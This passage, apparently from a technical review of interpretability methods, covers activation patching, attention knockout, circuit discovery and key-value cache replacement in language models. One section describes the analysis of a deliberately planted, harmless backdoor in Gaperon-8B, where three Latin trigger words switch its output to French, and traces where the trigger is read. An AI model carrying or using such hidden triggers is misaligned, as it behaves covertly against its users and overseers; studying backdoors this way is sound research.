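| Needs either: u + v − u × v | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adds them: (u + v)/2 | ½ | 1 | −½ |

The first row is the product from the earlier discussion of mediation, and a map of single cells would show no effect at either of its positions. If either number is enough on its own, each looks like the complete explanation. This might happen when a prompt names the country twice, because the model could read the country from either mention.

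The conclusion about the product reverses, as before, when the researcher copies corrupted states into the clean run. The conclusion in the second row also reverses, and each number now seems irrelevant. Running the experiment in both directions therefore distinguishes the three cases. Causal tracing only restores clean states, so it can miss cells that work together and doesn't show when a cell has a substitute.

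A positive effect at a cell shows that the cell carries some difference between the two inputs and that later computation responds to it. Other cells may carry the same difference, even if the effect equals T. The effect also does not show what form the difference takes. The state might contain the answer, or it might contain a pointer that makes the model fetch the answer from elsewhere, as in some tasks where tokens must be matched to one another.

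The movie review comes close to the additive case. In the 24-block Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching either the adjective or the verb at layer 2 moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. The model still reads the other word as it was in the base prompt. At layer 10, patching the verb's state moves the answer by only 0.09 T, presumably because most of the information the model takes from the verb has already moved to other positions.

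Pythia-410m, the model mentioned earlier, was the only one of seven in which patching the two word positions overshot T. Patching the adjective and the verb together moved its answer by 120.3 per cent of T at layer 14 and 121.7 per cent at layer 15, so copying the remaining positions too must move the answer back by about a fifth of T. Meng and colleagues also saw negative effects in the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, at positions before the last subject token.

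Tanyel and Ayvaz measure each cell in its *best context* to catch cells that matter only in combination. They patch the cell both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, such as the subject. In the second case, they subtract the effect of patching the other region alone. They use one set of prompts to choose the setting with the larger effect, and another set to measure the effect in that setting. In the toy case, u has a best-context effect of 1 both when the output needs u and v and when either is enough, so this method finds cells that a one-way map would miss. These effects are not shares of T, because those of u and v add up to 2.

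They drew such maps for 78 tasks in six models with up to about a billion parameters. Where the best context involved a second region, it added a median of only 0.002 T. Pairs of cells that have an effect only when copied together therefore seem uncommon in these mostly grammatical tasks. Larger combinations could still be common, because the measure misses any effect that needs three regions at once. It also patches only the last token of each region.

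### Copying only part of a state

A map can also show an effect at cells that the model does not use for the difference in question. This happens when researchers copy only one learned direction of a state. In *distributed alignment search* (DAS), they train the direction so that copying the state's component along it makes the model give the source answer. Copying this component can move the answer more than copying the whole state does. In the movie review, copying the DAS direction at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.86 T, while copying the whole state there moved it by 0.09 T.

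Copying one component of a state can change the output even when copying the whole state does not, as in this two-number example adapted from Tanyel and Ayvaz. The state is (0, 0) in the base run and (1, 0) in the source run, and the output is the second number. Copying the whole state has no effect, because the second number is 0 in both runs. The component of (1, 0) along the diagonal is (½, ½), so copying only that component changes the state to (½, ½), which neither prompt produces, and raises the output by ½. This happens because the learned direction, here the diagonal, combines the first number, which differs between the prompts, with the second, which determines the output.

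In a transformer, such a patch can also change where the model attends. The DAS patch at the verb makes a later head at the last position attend more strongly to the verb than copying the whole state does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the effect of the DAS patch fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T.

Across the six models, the change in the prompt reached 18,221 cells, and at 16,489 of them DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. At 4,300 cells, DAS moved the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect even in its best context. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was larger than 0.43 T. Holding the attention weights fixed removed three quarters of their total, but only 10 per cent of the effect of copying the whole state, summed over all the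 cells.

Attention is not always the cause. In a second template, about a visit to a doctor, a DAS direction at the word "very" had an effect of 0.49 T, while copying the whole state had almost no effect. Fixing the attention weights removed only 12 per cent of the direction's effect. No attention follows the readout, but DAS there still moved the movie review's answer by 2.98 T. Because the readout is a complete cut, the inputs can account for only 1 T.

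Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the usual training loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to reproduce T at the readout, its effect was within about 3 per cent of T in the median case. Inside the network, a direction trained to match the effect of the whole state at the same cell also came close. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether the effects that only learned directions produce are an illusion or a sign of structure that other inputs might activate. Either way, those effects do not show that the difference between the two prompts passes through the cell. To test that, a researcher should also copy the whole state.

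### Circuits that depend on position

Researchers also patch connections between components such as attention heads and MLPs to find a *circuit*, a small set of connections that is enough for the model to do a particular task. Models have too many connections to patch one by one, so automatic methods usually estimate each connection's effect from a gradient. Many of these methods then add up a connection's estimates over all token positions and keep or discard the connection at every position.

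*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that come from summing a connection's estimated effects over token positions. If a connection has an estimated effect of +10 at the subject and −10 at the last token, the sum is zero, so the method discards a connection that matters at both positions. The sum also ranks a weak connection with an effect of 1 at each of 15 positions above a stronger one with an effect of 10 at a single position. Averaging instead of summing would cause the same errors.

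To see how often effects of opposite sign cancel, they scored the connections of GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They compared rankings that allowed this cancellation with rankings that did not. The top 1 per cent of connections differed by 17.1 per cent between the two, whereas rankings by the same rule on different subsets of the data differed by 3.9 per cent. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position, instead of by the sum of absolute effects, changed the top 1 per cent by 17.5 per cent.

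Their own method scores each connection separately at each position. For attention between positions, it estimates the effects of replacing the query, key and value one at a time. This separates changes in what a head transfers from changes in where it reads, whereas a map of cells combines them. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", the circuits it found matched the full model about as well as the older circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

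Prompts of different lengths make this harder, because position five may be a verb in one prompt and part of a name in another. Haklay and colleagues divide every prompt into labelled spans that always come in the same order. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject span. For each pair of spans, they add up the scores of all connections between the spans' tokens and average the totals over prompts. They then choose a circuit at the level of spans and translate it back into tokens for each prompt.

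Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, proposed the spans and applied them. It did better when it was also given the tokens that most influenced the output. Without that information, it put all four digits of the first year into one span, while the human version separated the last two digits, which decide the answer. Positive and negative effects inside a long span can still cancel when they are summed. Prompts whose parts come in a different order cannot share a set of spans.

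To test a circuit, Haklay and colleagues replace the signals on every connection outside it at once and check whether the model still gives the same answer. This test gives stronger evidence than any map of single cells that nothing outside the circuit matters, but the result depends on the replacement signals. In the task with Mary and John, these signals come from sentences with the same structure and different names, so any information that the structure alone provides can still travel outside the circuit.

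### The last position in a long context

The movie review has only a few words after the changed ones. In a long prompt, the differences may lie in more than a thousand earlier positions, and the last position has to collect the information it needs from them. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) measured how early it has collected this information. The prompts, given to Llama-3.1-8B, were 1,400-token random walks among 16 ordinary nouns. In one version the nouns formed a four-by-four grid, in which each word could follow only its neighbours, and in the other a ring.

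The two prompts in each pair ended in the same word, so the last position's state was identical at layer 0 and copying it there would have had no effect. Any difference in that state at later layers must have come from earlier positions through attention. Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied the state from the source walk into the base walk and measured the average logit of the source graph's neighbours minus that of the base graph's neighbours. Averaged over 200 pairs, the effect was 0.598 of T at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

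The figure for layer 30 is close to what the architecture requires, because only one of the model's 32 blocks remains after it. The figure for layer 16 is more informative, because copying a single cell out of the 1,400 in its row, about halfway up the network, produces about 60 per cent of the change. The last position can still read the other columns in every later block, and those columns still contain the base walk. Experiments that transplant cached keys and values replace what the last position reads from those columns.

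Li and Janson used a different method to estimate the importance of such late reads in GPT-2 XL. At the last position, they replaced the output of every attention layer above a chosen point with trained constants, which blocked any further information from other positions. When the chosen point was about layer 35 of 48 or later, the loss relative to the full model's own predictions was below 0.01, so the last position already had nearly all the information it needed from other positions.

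Kowalyshyn and colleagues also tried to find out what the copied state contains. A model could do the task by copying word pairs it has already seen or by inferring the shape of the graph. To distinguish the two, they looked at neighbours in the source graph whose connection to the last word never occurred in the base prompt. Copying the state favoured these neighbours too, by 0.492 logits at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30, which they take as evidence that the model does more than replay transitions. But the copied state comes from the source run, whose 1,400-token walk probably included most of those connections. The last position could have picked up the right neighbours in that run by simple copying, and the patch would still have transferred them.

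## Experiments that block attention between positions

When Kowalyshyn and colleagues copied the last position's state halfway up the network, the later blocks could still attend to the 1,400-token walk in the base prompt. Attention knockout prevents this kind of attention in blocks the researcher chooses, to measure how much an answer depends on it.

### The operation and its side effects

In each attention head, the score that position i gives to position j is

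s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + M(i, j)

where q and k are the query and the key, d is the number of entries in each, and M is the causal mask, which is 0 for j up to i and −∞ for every later position. To knock out a connection, the researcher picks source positions, target positions and blocks, and sets M(i, j) to −∞ for each target i and source j in every head of those blocks. In "The capital of France is the city of", stopping the last position from reading "France" in blocks 10 to 18 means changing one mask entry in each of nine blocks.

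The other weights then grow, because they must still sum to one. Suppose a head gives the blocked positions a total weight of p. Let b be the average of the values at those positions and r the average at all the others, both weighted by attention. Knockout changes the head's output from

p · b + (1 − p) · r

to r alone, which means that the softmax has divided every remaining weight by 1 − p. If p is 2 per cent, this hardly matters. If p is 90 per cent, the remaining weights become ten times as large. The answer may suffer because b is missing or because there is suddenly so much more of r.

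This side effect is most serious at the first token. Many heads give that token most of their weight regardless of the prompt, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Some models put the same start marker before every prompt, and the causal mask keeps the rest of the prompt out of the marker's column. The column is therefore identical in every run, so blocking it removes no information about the prompt. Yet Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found in *All for One* that blocking it devastated performance, and they left the marker readable in all their experiments.

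Results in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) give some support to the idea that the softmax is responsible. GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models tested depended strongly on the first token, but the Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention, did not. Blocking a connection in Mamba means setting one entry of a matrix to zero, and the other entries don't rise because there is no softmax. If a prompt has no start marker, its first word can become the sink. Blocking the subject in "Beats Music is owned by" might then remove the sink as well, and a researcher could mistake the damage for lost information about the company.

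Researchers usually apply the block over a window of several layers, because information stopped at one layer can cross at the next. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) saw information get around narrow windows, so they settled on nine layers. Wide windows are less precise. Endy and colleagues compared widths from 1 to 15 layers in Mamba models and found short spikes at particular layers with narrow windows, and larger but smoother effects with wide ones. A nine-layer window covers 37.5 per cent of their smallest models, so they recommend narrower windows for those.

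Experiments usually measure the relative change in the probability of the model's original answer. This probability can also rise. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the right answer became more likely, probably because the question had become easier. In two Mamba models, Endy and colleagues found that blocking the last token's connection to itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, regardless of its initial value. They have no explanation for this.

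### When the relation and the subject arrive

Geva and colleagues devised knockout to find out how the last position gets the answer to a factual prompt. Endy and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 with 672 facts that every model in their comparison completed correctly. They blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the relation ("is owned by"), nine layers at a time.

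Blocking attention to the relation did the most damage in the very early layers, and the damage shrank as the blocked window moved to later layers. Blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the late-intermediate layers. So the last position receives information from the relation first and from the subject later. Endy and colleagues note that their result for the subject matches an earlier finding by Geva and colleagues. They saw the same order in GPT-2 models of three sizes.

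The delay makes sense if the subject's column needs processing before it becomes useful. Endy and colleagues report that, in the original analysis, relevant attributes first accumulated at the subject token through the MLPs of the early layers. This agrees with Meng and colleagues' tracing results at the last subject token.

Knockout alone cannot confirm this account, because the subject's column might by then contain either the answer or only a richer description of the subject, from which the answer must still be computed at the last position.

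The task does not require this order either. Mamba models also depend on the subject in the late-intermediate layers, but they depend on the relation in later layers than GPT-2 does. The facts were the same for every model, so the difference must come from the models, and Endy and colleagues attribute it to the architecture.

### Testing whether one position is enough

The last position's state at layer c and its reads in the blocks above c form a cut, as shown earlier. If a researcher blocks all those reads, everything that distinguishes one prompt from another must pass through the state. If the answer doesn't change, the state at c is enough to produce it. If the answer becomes wrong, the later reads were supplying necessary information, and the state was only a partial cut. The start marker can stay readable, since its keys and values are the same for every prompt.

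A failure is less conclusive than a success, because the increase in the remaining attention weights can also cause a wrong answer. A success shows that the model can answer correctly without the later reads, but it still makes them in an ordinary run. These reads bring back information from the base prompt, so activation patching at layer c may have an effect well below T even when the state passes this test.

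Li and Janson's version of this test used trained constants instead of a mask, and the last position of GPT-2 XL passed the test from about layer 35 of 48 onward. Mamidanna and colleagues found a much earlier point for mental arithmetic. They gave Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks, sums such as "42 + 20 − 15", with numbers from 0 to 100 and answers from 0 to 999. The model had to answer immediately with a single token.

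They used two techniques to strip the model down. *Context-aware mean ablation* makes a token wait, which means that its state cannot contain information about the other numbers in the prompt. To make the token "20" wait for 15 blocks, they run the model on many prompts that have 20 in the same place and random numbers elsewhere, average the state at that position after block 15, and put the average in place of the real state. In symbols, the new state at position t is

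x̃(t, ℓ) = E[ x(t, ℓ) | token t ]

where ℓ is the number of blocks to wait and the average E is over prompts of the same form. The average still reflects the number 20 and the fact that the prompt is a sum with three terms, but nothing about 42 or 15.

*Attention-based peeking* reverses knockout by specifying the positions each token may read instead of the ones it may not. The researchers set the mask to −∞ for all other positions.

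They applied these techniques to sums of the form A + B + C in three steps. They number the blocks from 0, but the numbers here start at 1. First, they made all tokens wait through progressively more blocks. The model kept its accuracy when the tokens waited through the first 15 blocks and lost it abruptly at 16. Next, from block 16 onwards, they let every token except the last attend only to itself and the start marker. This did not reduce accuracy. Finally, they limited the number of blocks in which the last position could attend to the others. Two blocks were enough, even though the last position could attend only to itself and the start marker in blocks 18 to 32.

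The reduced model correctly answered 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model had solved. Eight tokens lie between the start marker and the last position in these prompts, so all the information about the three numbers passes through sixteen reads, eight in block 16 and eight in block 17. The remaining 15 blocks compute the answer from the last position's state alone.

Using the logit lens, Mamidanna and colleagues found that the right answer is usually among the three highest-scoring tokens only from about layer 24, in both the full and the reduced model. The state at layer 17 therefore determines the answer, but the remaining 15 blocks still have to convert it into a form that the output matrix can read.

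Removing attention heads reduced the sixteen reads further. Blocks 16 and 17 have 64 heads between them, and the model was still 95.5 per cent accurate without the 59 least important. Three of the most important heads each attend to a different one of the three numbers. These heads behave much the same in the full model, which suggests that the reduced model still works the way the full model does.

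In the reduced model, only the last column can contain a partial sum, because the other columns never receive each other's values. The full model therefore doesn't need partial sums in the earlier columns to get the right answer. For example, it doesn't need to compute A + B in the column for B and then add C, although it may still compute some partial sums in those columns.

### What knockout alone would have missed

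Mamidanna and colleagues also tried ordinary knockout, letting each token read only itself and the start marker during the 15 waiting blocks. The model then got none of the sums right. With the averaged states, which contain no combined numbers, it got almost everything right, so the knockout result doesn't show that the numbers have to be combined early. The early reads seem to provide general context, such as the fact that the prompt is a sum, and knockout removes this context along with the numbers. Three other substitutes also failed completely, including the raw embeddings and an average over random tokens.

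To find out whether the full model also relies on blocks 16 and 17, the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the other tokens (except the start marker) in one block at a time. This caused a large drop on all eight kinds of sum they tested when done in block 16, and on all but two when done in block 17. They didn't need to cut attention across a window of several layers, because no later block made up for the loss.

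Block 14 also mattered for A − B − C and A − B + C. This is puzzling because the reduced model's tokens are still waiting in block 14, yet that model gets 99.5 per cent of the A − B − C sums right. Mamidanna and colleagues leave the question open, but one possible explanation is again that knockout removes general context while averaging preserves it.

The table shows how the same reduced model performed on other tasks. The last column counts only the prompts that the full model answered correctly.

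| Prompt | Full Llama-3-8B correct | Reduced model correct, of those |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem about cookies, A + B | 99.8% | 0.5% |
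| Python program that prints a + b | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The low figure for A − B + C may have little to do with the method, because the full model rarely solves these sums either. Llama-3.1-8B does solve them, and the same reduction preserves 96.7 per cent of its right answers.

The failures on word problems and Python programs are real, because these prompts involve the same addition and the full model almost never gets it wrong. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that understanding a story or a program takes components that their reduced model lacks. It isn't clear from this result which restriction causes the failures. The tokens may need to exchange information before block 16, or the last position may need to attend to them in more than two blocks. So nobody has shown that the last position's state at layer 17 is enough for these prompts.

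The pattern is also weaker in older models. Unmodified, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J get fewer than 60 per cent of simple additions right, and their tokens can wait for only about 11 blocks if accuracy is to stay decent. In the reduced versions that Mamidanna and colleagues chose, the tokens wait for nine blocks and the last position then attends to them for seven or eight. These versions preserve between 44 and 79 per cent of the right answers. All four models represent each number as a single token. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so the technique would need changes to work on them.

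### Finding when a trigger is read

A researcher who doesn't know where to start blocking can extend the blocked range one layer at a time, from the bottom up or the top down. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did both in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied Gaperon-8B, a model with 32 layers whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during training. When three particular Latin words, nine tokens in all, follow an English text, the model continues in French. Kulumba and colleagues measured the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words.

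They blocked the trigger by setting its keys and values to zero at the chosen layers. This differs slightly from the usual knockout, which sets the attention score to −∞. A key of zero gives a score of 0, so the position still takes up some attention, but its zero value contributes nothing.

Blocking attention layer by layer, upwards from the first block, removed the French signal immediately, and the signal never returned as more layers were blocked. Working downwards from the last block had no effect at first, then gradually weakened the signal until the blocking reached block 18. The researchers conclude that blocks 1 and 18 are critical, and that by block 18 attention has read the trigger and written it into the residual stream.

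Their patching results point to an earlier stage. When they corrupted the trigger and restored the original state at the last position only, most of the recovery appeared between blocks 4 and 8. They call the role of block 18 unclear, because removing its attention output did not reduce the effect of the trigger enough to explain the result.

The way they blocked the trigger may partly explain the difference. Zeroing an entry removes it for every position that would read it, including the other trigger tokens. In the first block, this could prevent the word pieces from combining with each other, before the last position has anything useful to read. The last position is also the ninth token of the trigger, so the masking may have stopped it from reading its own entry. Blocking only the last position's reads of the other eight tokens would separate these possibilities. The last position seems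 to have the necessary information by some point between blocks 8 and 18.

Kulumba and colleagues also replaced the last position's state with a corrupted one at a single layer, and the French signal disappeared whichever layer they chose. They describe the whole circuit as a pipeline through one position, with no parallel route. This fits the evidence well in the upper layers, where corrupting any of the other eight trigger tokens had almost no effect from block 29 onwards. It does not follow near the bottom, where the last position contains little besides the trigger's own last token. Corrupting that token breaks the trigger, but the other eight are still essential, so the last position's state is necessary there without being a cut. When the researchers restored only that state after block 4, they recovered 1 per cent of the effect if noise had replaced the trigger, and 47 per cent if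 ordinary English words had.

### Routes through intermediate tokens

In the arithmetic task, the last position reads each number directly, but models that answer questions about videos mostly seem to use indirect routes. Kim and colleagues studied a version of LLaVA-NeXT-7B they had trained on videos. The model receives eight frames as 1,152 tokens, followed by a question and a list of possible answers, and the last position has to produce the right option.

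Blocking attention between groups of tokens revealed three stages. In the early and middle layers, the tokens of later frames attend to those of earlier frames. Blocking this attention in the first 16 layers reduced accuracy on questions that the model had answered correctly by between 18 and 61 per cent, depending on the task. In one case, the model answered that a person who was standing up was sitting down on a chair. Over roughly the same layers, the tokens of the question and the options attend to the video tokens. The last position then attends to the text tokens in the middle and later layers, and gets most of its information from those of the correct option.

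The route to that option also depends on the type of question. For questions about the order of actions or a change of scene, the option's tokens attend directly to the video's tokens. For questions about the direction in which an object moves or the number of moving objects, information about the object goes first to the question's tokens and then to the option's. This second route crosses between columns three times before it reaches the readout.

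Kim and colleagues then kept only the 42 per cent of attention connections that had seemed important and blocked the rest, including all direct attention from the last position to the video. Accuracy on TVBench, a test of questions about events in time, was 51.2 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the full model. Blocking the same number at random reduced accuracy to 40.1 per cent. Three other models gave similar results.

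For this task, a knockout between the video and the last position would therefore have almost no effect, even though the answer depends on the video. Nearly all the information from the video reaches the last position through indirect paths, which were only a possibility in the prompt about France. But equal accuracy is weaker evidence than the prompt-by-prompt comparison in the arithmetic study, because the reduced model may get different questions right than the full model does.

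### High attention, little effect

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) show in *Progressive Cramming* that where a model puts its attention can be a badly misleading guide to which connections are important, though researchers often use it to find them. They train a single input vector so that a frozen language model, given only this vector to start from, can write out a long text word for word. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector can encode more than a thousand tokens on average.

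Placing the vector before an ordinary prompt lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of plausible continuations, from 61.9 to 40.8 per cent, although the model still has access to the original text. The vector also attracts between 20 and 60 per cent of the attention in some layers, which is a plausible cause of the drop.

Tarasov and colleagues tested the explanation by stopping all later positions from reading the vector in chosen layers. The layers with the most attention to the vector are late in the network, and blocking any one of them changed little. Blocking just one of the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text, but HellaSwag accuracy, if anything, rose slightly.

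The researchers also blocked ranges of layers, since a single late layer might seem unimportant only because the layers around it read the same vector. Blocking from the first layer upwards returned HellaSwag accuracy to normal after only the first several layers, but blocking from the last layer downwards hardly improved it until the range reached the early layers. They found the same asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

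The vector has already influenced the other columns before the late layers attend to it, so blocking that attention cannot remove the earlier influence. Attention to the vector in the late layers may add very little, since a large weight on a small or uninformative value has little effect. The vector is also at the first token position, where attention sinks usually form.

This experiment includes a check on the side effects of knockout. If the researchers block the vector in every layer, it cannot affect any other position, so the model behaves as if the vector were not there. Accuracy is then the same as normal, so the mask itself does no harm when it covers all layers.

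### Estimating routes from a single run

Knockout requires a new run for each connection or window tested. Other methods use one ordinary run to estimate which routes are important, but researchers need to check these estimates against interventions.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start at the readout and work down through the grid, keeping only the connections that contribute enough to the state above. Each state is a sum of vectors, one from the residual stream and others from the MLP and the attention heads. They split each head's output further, into one vector for each position it reads. This takes the values into account as well as the attention weights. If y is the sum and z one of the vectors in it, its importance is proportional to

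max( ‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0 )

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute sizes of a vector's entries. A vector close to the sum scores highly, and one that points the other way scores zero. For example, if single numbers 2 and 1 add up to 3, their shares are two thirds and one third. If the numbers are 5 and −2, the sum is again 3, but the first gets all the importance and the second none, even though removing the −2 would change the sum from 3 to 5. Importance in this sense is not the effect of an intervention.

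Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that other researchers had found by patching GPT-2 small on two tasks: the prompt in which John gives a drink to Mary, and the prompt about a war that lasted from 1741 to a later year. Most of the heads in both circuits were also among the most important in the routes. The routes included other heads that were active on almost every prompt. In the task with Mary and John, these heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt. Their method took 5 seconds for 50 examples, while an automatic patching method took 8 minutes.

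Ferrando and Voita also found a problem with the contrast prompts that the patching researchers had used for the task with years. The first year in these prompts ended in "01", and the heads that compare numbers were just as active on them, since the model still has to choose a number above 01. When the year ended in "00" instead, these heads became less important. They take this as a sign that patching is fragile. It is also what one would expect from a method that accounts only for the difference between two prompts. Their comparison shows that the estimates pick out relevant heads, but it doesn't test whether information follows the routes between positions.

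*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses only the attention weights and compares the result with an intervention. It treats the grid as an electrical network in which a strong connection has a low resistance. Moving to another position has a resistance of 2/a, where a is the attention weight averaged over a block's heads. Staying in the same column has a resistance of 2/(1 + a), which is always between 1 and 2. A token's score is 1 divided by the total resistance of its lowest-resistance path to the readout. A direct read with a weight of 0.05 has a resistance of 40, so an indirect route with two reads of 0.2, at 10 each, would have a lower resistance.

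To test the scores, Jin and colleagues replaced single tokens in 576 prompts and measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for its answer. In four models with up to four billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and effect averaged 0.52 to 0.68. The effects of two different random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so the scores come fairly close to the limit set by noise in the test. Much of this correlation comes from separating the relevant facts from filler. Among the other tokens in the synthetic prompts, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33.

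Methods that add up all paths did much worse. One, *attention rollout*, multiplies the weights along each path and sums the results. Another, *attention flow*, computes how much could flow through the whole network at once. Neither method's correlation with the measured effects exceeded 0.37 in any of the nine sets of prompts. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

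The reason is that earlier tokens have more paths to the readout. In a model with 28 blocks, 28 paths lead to the readout from the token just before the last, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token a hundred places back. If every path contributes something, the earliest tokens have the most influence regardless of what they contain.

Replacing a token changes what it sends along all its paths at once. The test therefore shows that the score can be used to identify which tokens matter, but not that the information takes the shortest path. For the token that holds the answer, that path is a single direct read in at least 94 per cent of prompts. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, this read is mostly at layer 20 of 28 on the synthetic tasks. Jin and colleagues offer this layer as a hypothesis, and blocking the last position's reads of the answer token around layer 20 could test it.

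## Experiments that replace stored keys and values

Knockout stops one position from reading information from an earlier one. A researcher can also let the later position read from the earlier one but change what it reads, by replacing the keys and values stored for the earlier position.

A position's entry in the key-value cache contains keys and values for every block, computed from that position's column at layers 0 to L−1. Replacing the entry therefore changes everything later tokens can get from that column, whereas activation patching usually starts by changing a single cell.

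The two operations also differ in what the model recomputes afterwards. After a patch, it recomputes every cell that depends on the patched one. Researchers usually edit the cache after the model has processed the prompt, so the entries for later positions remain as the model computed them from the old version. In "The capital of France is the city of", suppose a researcher replaces the entry at "France" with the one from the Italy prompt just before the model processes the final "of". The final "of" now reads "Italy" at that position, but the entries for "is", "the" and "city" may still carry information about France. Replacing one entry therefore tests only direct reads from that position by tokens processed after the edit.

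If she replaces the entries of all the earlier positions, the model must then write what it would have written after the Italy prompt, because the cache and the newest token together form a cut. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) proves that identical caches lead to identical text if the model uses a causal mask, position encodings that depend only on a token's index, and decoding without randomness.

### One changed word in a rule

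Programs that act on a user's behalf often send a model the same long instructions many times with one detail changed, such as the status of an order. Overwriting only that detail's cache entry would save nearly all the computation. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tried this and found that the model went on acting on the old value. (Prefill is the pass in which the model processes the prompt.)

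One test prompt, about 958 tokens long, begins with account details, including the customer's role. A policy with one relevant rule and thirty irrelevant ones follows, then a list of tools and a request for a refund. The model should carry out the request if the role is "verified_admin" and must pass the case to a human team if it is "suspended_user". Li measures *recovery*, the effect of a replacement divided by T. Replacing only the entry for the role gave a recovery of −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B. Recomputing everything after it as well gave 1.0, which was guaranteed because this produces the same cache as a fresh run.

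This experiment doesn't show whether the later entries hold a conclusion about what to do or only copies of the role. To find out, Li kept the role at "verified_admin" and changed the rule. The new rule sends one named role to the human team and lets every other role proceed. When it names "verified_admin", the model should escalate, and when it names "suspended_user", the model should issue the refund. The account details are identical in both prompts, so copies of them cannot explain a difference in the answer.

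The table gives the recovery for each replacement. The last two columns come from a companion test of how many later positions are needed.

| Model | Changed rule token | All later entries | Eight best later positions | Eight random later positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.007 | 1.004 | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.007 | 1.009 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.005 |
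| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.001 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The later entries carry the whole change, and the token that caused it carries almost none. Li calls these later entries *notes*.

The description of the test is slightly inconsistent. Li counts the change to the rule as one token, but a role name takes up two tokens in the account details. If the patch covered only one of those two tokens, the other would have counted among the later entries. This probably doesn't explain the result, since replacing both tokens of the role in the first experiment had almost no effect either.

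### Why the changed token stops mattering

Word order limits which columns can hold the conclusion. The account role comes first, so the column for the role named in the rule can use both roles and encode whether they match. The causal mask prevents that column from using the rest of the sentence, which specifies the action. The first column with access to the role, the condition and the action is near the end of the rule.

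During prefill, columns from there onwards read the earlier ones, combine the pieces and store the result in their own keys and values. The researcher then replaces the entry for the named role without recomputing the later columns, so they still contain the old conclusion. When the model processes the last position, its heads read a finished conclusion from the later entries but only one part of a rule from the changed entry. To reach the new answer, the last position would have to ignore the finished conclusion, read the role and the rule again, and work out the consequence in its remaining blocks.

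The architecture allows the last position to read each input directly and compute the answer itself, and it does so in the mental arithmetic that Mamidanna and colleagues studied. The near-zero recoveries show that it doesn't do so in Li's task. The changed word still matters there, because swapping it at layer 0 and letting the model recompute the rest would have produced an effect of exactly T.

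A further experiment replaced the later cache entries with those from a run with the opposite conclusion, while keeping the original entries for the role and the rule. The decision followed the replaced entries, with recoveries between 0.98 and 1.02. No prompt would produce this cache, because its later entries contradict the role and the rule. But the result is what one would expect if direct reads of the role and the rule contribute nothing to the decision.

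Li also compared the depths at which the conclusion appears in different columns. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, a linear probe could decode it at one of the later tokens starting 31 to 39 per cent of the way up the network, while the logit lens at the last position settled on the final answer only at 73 to 77 per cent. In Llama, which has 32 blocks, these depths are roughly layers 10 and 23. In Gemma and Mistral, the ranges are 19 to 26 per cent for the probe and 47 to 48 per cent for the logit lens.

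The gap fits the idea that the model stores the conclusion before retrieving it, but the comparison sets a trained probe against the logit lens, and a probe can detect information long before the logit lens does. In the arithmetic task, the last position's state determined the answer several layers before the logit lens showed it. The last position in Li's task may likewise contain the conclusion well before the logit lens shows it, so a probe trained on that position would give a fairer comparison.

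### How few positions carry the conclusion

In an example that Li describes, the most influential positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the words of the final instruction to name a tool. The eight most influential positions recover about three quarters of the change in the first three models, and the top sixteen recover 86 to 92 per cent. Eight random positions recover at most 3.5 per cent, and sixteen at most 6 per cent.

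Gemma and Mistral don't fit this description well. They did a different task, in which the answer was "cancel" or "deny", and eight random positions already recovered about half of the change, so the conclusion must be available in many places. Li still takes the result as a replication because the eight best positions did better. Li chose the best positions by ranking their individual effects, so the high figures are overstated if Li measured them on the same prompts used for the ranking.

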